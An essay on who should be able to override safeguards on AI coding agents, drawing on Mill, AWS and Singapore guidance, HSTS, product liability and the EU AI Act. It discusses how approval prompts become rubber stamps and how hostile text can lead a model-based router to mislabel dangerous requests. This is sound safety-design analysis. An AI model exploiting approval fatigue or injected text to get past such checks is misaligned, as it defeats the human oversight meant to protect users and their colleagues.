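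A programmer who sees a prompt showing "python3 setup.py" learns almost nothing about what the file will do, whereas "This bridge is unsafe" is nearly all the man needs to know. Someone who approves that prompt has not accepted the risk in Mill's sense. In the branch case, the user may never have wanted to delete the shared copies, just as the man never wanted to fall in. Holding the command until the user has seen what it would delete does not infringe anyone's liberty. Mill's reason for seizing someone without warning is that there is no time to warn him. A program can pause an agent for as long as a warning takes, so that reason rarely applies unless nobody is there to answer.

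Mill makes exceptions for children, for the delirious and for anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. A programmer answering the fiftieth approval prompt of the afternoon might qualify. But most people at work are absorbed in something, so a designer could use this last exception to justify blocking almost anything. The exception supports blocking an action only until the person can think about it.

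The loss often falls on other people too. Mill holds people accountable for conduct that harms others, so a user can accept the risk of deleting branches for their own work, but not for a colleague's unfinished work on the server. Mill adds that harm to others does not always justify interference, since anyone who wins a competition disappoints the losers. Likewise, a team need not block every action that might inconvenience a colleague.

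Blocking a tool is milder than seizing a person, because a programmer can usually type the command by hand. Someone who can't program and depends on the agent to manage their files doesn't have that option. Mill argued that raising a product's price prohibits it to anyone who can't afford the increase, and a block on an agent can likewise prohibit an action to people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

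Mill's proposal for selling poisons offers a compromise between warnings and hard blocks. He wanted poisons labelled, because no buyer could want to be unaware that a drug was poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always be expensive and would sometimes make the poison impossible to get. Instead, he suggested that the seller could record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, and that a third person might have to be present if the buyer had no prescription. These rules would barely inconvenience honest buyers but would make it harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

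A log of overrides also deters deliberate misuse but does less to prevent honest mistakes. In one of Strom's hospital trials, requiring doctors to give a reason for an override worked no better than an ordinary alert.

### Comparing the possible holders

The liberty argument supports letting users override a safeguard when they understand the risk and would bear the loss themselves. Otherwise, someone else may be better placed to decide.

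| Holder | What they know | What they stand to lose | How fast they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The purpose of the task, but often not the command's effects | Their own work, and part of any shared loss | Seconds, if present |
| Colleague | Their own branches and the shared project | Their own work, if the action affects it | Minutes to days |
| Administrator | The organisation's systems, but little about the task | Blame for a leak or an outage | Minutes to days for an exception |
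| Vendor | How the agent fails across many customers | Customers, reputation and perhaps lawsuits | Days or weeks to change a rule |
| Law | Harms that recur, including harms to outsiders | Little in any single case | Usually years |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends as a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more power than they have themselves. This prevents a junior employee who has no access to the payroll from using an agent to read it. It would not help in the branch case if, as on many teams, every programmer already has permission to delete any branch.

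A colleague is a good choice to override a safeguard if they own the branch, but otherwise they may be just another tired reviewer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security advice from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences, with the key factors highlighted. But its baseline requires a reviewer for every low-risk change, which for a busy coding agent would produce much of the fatigue it warns about.

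A reviewer may also be asleep or on holiday. AWS advises teams to set a time limit, after which the request goes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe response, usually blocking the action. IMDA likewise recommends denying actions when nobody can reach the human supervisor. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Few rejections and fast answers may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests, or that the agent is performing well.

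A reviewer can save time by approving a kind of action in advance. AWS says each such approval should cover a specific command or resource, and a team should be able to revoke it. It advises against approving every future action of a given type, which is what many Claude Code users do with broad allow rules. According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, limits permission to edit files to one session and may ask for approval again when a command resembles an approved one but includes something suspicious.

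An administrator can decide before anyone is rushing to finish a task, but knows less about the task than those working on it. GitLab doesn't let a single project loosen its group's rules. This protects the group if a project's team is careless, but it also prevents a team from correcting a rule that makes no sense for its work. The administrator may also be slow to correct the rule, because they would be blamed more for a leak than for wasting a few hours of other people's time.

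Someone also has to decide which override requests go to which holder. AWS recommends fixed rules for this, with a language model's assessment as an optional addition. It advises against leaving the decision to a model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because hostile text could cause it to label a dangerous request low-risk. A fixed rule could send each request to delete a branch to whoever last worked on that branch, or to an administrator if that person has left.

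### How a website can overrule its visitors

Someone other than the user can decide whether a safeguard may be overridden. In web browsers, for example, a website's owner can use a standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) to remove the visitor's option to click through a certificate error.

Under *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012), a site sends the browser an instruction over a secure connection that has no errors, and the browser stores it for a period the site's owner chooses. During that period, the browser converts the site's insecure links to secure ones and ends the connection if it finds any fault in the certificate. The standard advises browser makers not to offer a way to proceed, so the visitor can only wait and try again.

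Letting visitors override a browser's security warning creates a risk that Hodges and colleagues call "click-through insecurity". When someone logs in to a site, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies them on later visits. If an attacker intercepts the connection and the visitor clicks through the warning, the attacker can steal the cookie and use the real site as that visitor.

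A visitor to a website usually can't tell an attack from a badly configured server, but the site's owner knows that it should always have a valid certificate. Once the owner has committed to this, a certificate error means either an attack or a fault that the owner needs to fix. A fault will turn away visitors who could have used the site safely, but the owner loses those visitors' business and can end the block by repairing the certificate. The owner, who imposed the block, is therefore harmed by many of its false positives and has a reason to keep it accurate.

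An owner who applies HSTS to a whole domain may forget a section that has no secure connection, and visitors then can't reach that section. An attacker who tricks browsers into storing the instruction for an insecure site can make the whole site unusable. Partly because of these problems, Hodges and colleagues suggest that browsers might let users delete a stored instruction. They want deletion to be a "very deliberate and well-considered act", not something people click while trying to reach a page, and they warn browser makers not to let a hidden script do it.

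This still lets the user override the safeguard, but not at the moment they are tempted to. An agent's settings could work the same way if the agent can't change them. HSTS is a weaker precedent for letting a classifier overrule people, because a browser checks a certificate against exact rules and the site's owner can make sure that legitimate connections pass. Nobody can make sure that legitimate actions pass a classifier that has to guess what a user meant. The closest equivalent to HSTS for agents is a rule that a server's owner sets on the server itself.

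### Who answers for an approved mistake?

Suppose an agent asks to run the branch deletion, the user approves it, and a colleague loses a month's work. The company that makes the agent can point to the logged approval and blame the user, but the company chose what the prompt showed and how many prompts came before it. When most people in the same position would make the same mistake, as Anthropic's testers did, it makes little sense to blame one person's carelessness.

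Rules on human oversight can encourage this shift of blame. The EU's AI Act will require the makers of some AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Knowing about the bias does not reduce the number of prompts a reviewer has to get through. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, and that it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

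American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a 1998 summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute, though they don't have to. The Restatement treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A warning does not excuse such a defect. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out, it should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

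The older Restatement (Second) let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. The newer Restatement recognises that a warning may never reach the user, and that users may be inattentive or have little motivation to obey it. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court followed the newer approach in a case about a mechanic who was injured when a tyre exploded. He had fitted the tyre to a wheel of the wrong size, despite its warning label. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury had evidence that a safer design was available.

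By the same reasoning, the prompt "this cannot be undone" would not excuse a company that could have made deletion reversible at little expense. This is only an analogy, and courts might decide differently. Product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and a business that loses only working time may have to rely on its contract.

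The main counter-argument is that people should answer for the risks they choose. Someone who switches off every check to finish sooner benefits from the time saved. If the vendor had to pay for the resulting damage, careful customers would share the cost and careless ones would have less reason to change. The law can account for this without excusing the manufacturer entirely, because many American courts reduce an injured person's compensation according to their share of the fault.

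This argument is convincing when the user could see the danger and had a workable way to refuse. It is much weaker when an unreadable command arrives after 50 harmless ones, and it doesn't apply to the colleague, who made no choice. People can't tell these cases apart from a log that records only "approved". The log should also record what the prompt showed, so that people can judge whether the user had a fair chance to notice the problem.

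### What the rules require

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force, with two new bans since 2 December | Forbids certain uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires an ability to stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | Requires informing people |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary guidance | Recommends informing, stopping and limiting |
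| US standards work on agents | Under way since early 2026 | Imposes no duty so far |

Article 5 of the Act bans particular uses of AI, such as social scoring. The original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, under *Article 113*. A 2026 amendment raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. The new bans cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

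Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not release a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material, even if it was not designed to, unless reasonable safeguards, such as filters, reliably prevent this. The safeguards must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A notice about acceptable use would hardly be enough. For images of adults, only the person depicted can give permission, so the law gives the override to the person who would be harmed, much as a team might give it to the owner of a branch.

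Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include many used in hiring. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

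These powers let people override the AI, which is different from overriding a safeguard. Article 14 doesn't require that users be able to lift a block. It also doesn't require approval before every action, so an agent could delete all the branches before anyone reached the stop button. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Most ordinary coding agents would probably fall outside both groups.

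Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists agents among these systems and gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies must also mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start. The programmer already knows that the agent is an AI, and none of these rules would provide the warning they need about the branches it is about to delete.

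Singapore's framework deals with agents much more directly, but it is guidance, not law. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including permanent deletion. It also recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data from the start and telling users what the agent can do.

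American work on agents is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology began a programme in February on how agents identify themselves, work together and stay secure. The law firm Pillsbury describes a related paper on agents' identity and authorisation, and sessions to hear from the finance, health and education sectors. Better ways to identify agents would help a server tell an agent's request from its user's, which it must do before it can apply a stricter rule to the agent.

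### Leaving the decision to vendors

The law doesn't regulate most agent actions, so vendors make many of the rules themselves. For example, Anthropic's hard denies apply to every customer using auto mode. A user's request can't unlock them, though customers can avoid them by leaving auto mode. No legislature voted on these rules, and Anthropic can change them at any time.

Vendors have some advantages. They see failures across many customers, so they may recognise a danger before any one customer does. They can also act quickly. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research tested it, while the EU postponed its oversight duty by at least a year. A vendor whose agent destroys a customer's database can expect bad publicity and lost sales.

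But vendors also profit when people use agents more, and fewer prompts make agents easier to use. A vendor would therefore have a reason to remove even useful prompts, though this doesn't make auto mode a bad safeguard. A vendor can also forbid too much, because a widely reported leak would damage its reputation, while thousands of small refusals mostly waste its customers' time.

Competition should correct some of this. Mill thought that sellers generally provide good products at low prices when buyers are free to go elsewhere. But buyers have to be able to judge the product, and users who rarely see what a safeguard misses may switch to the agent that interrupts them least. Colleagues and strangers whom the agent harms can't put pressure on the vendor by switching, because they aren't its customers.

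Mill saw a similar conflict of interest in sellers of alcohol, who profit when people drink too much. He opposed banning the trade because people also need sellers for legitimate use, but he thought the conflict justified restrictions and guarantees. A government could similarly let vendors of AI agents write their own lists of forbidden actions but require them to publish the lists, give notice of changes and have outsiders measure both kinds of error.

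Customers should also be able to make a vendor's rules stricter, but they should be able to relax them only when the loss would be their own. If a company wants its agent to delete the company's old databases, it is risking its own property, and a vendor that refuses is being paternalistic in Mill's sense. No customer should be able to override a rule against breaking into someone else's computers, because that puts other people's property at risk.
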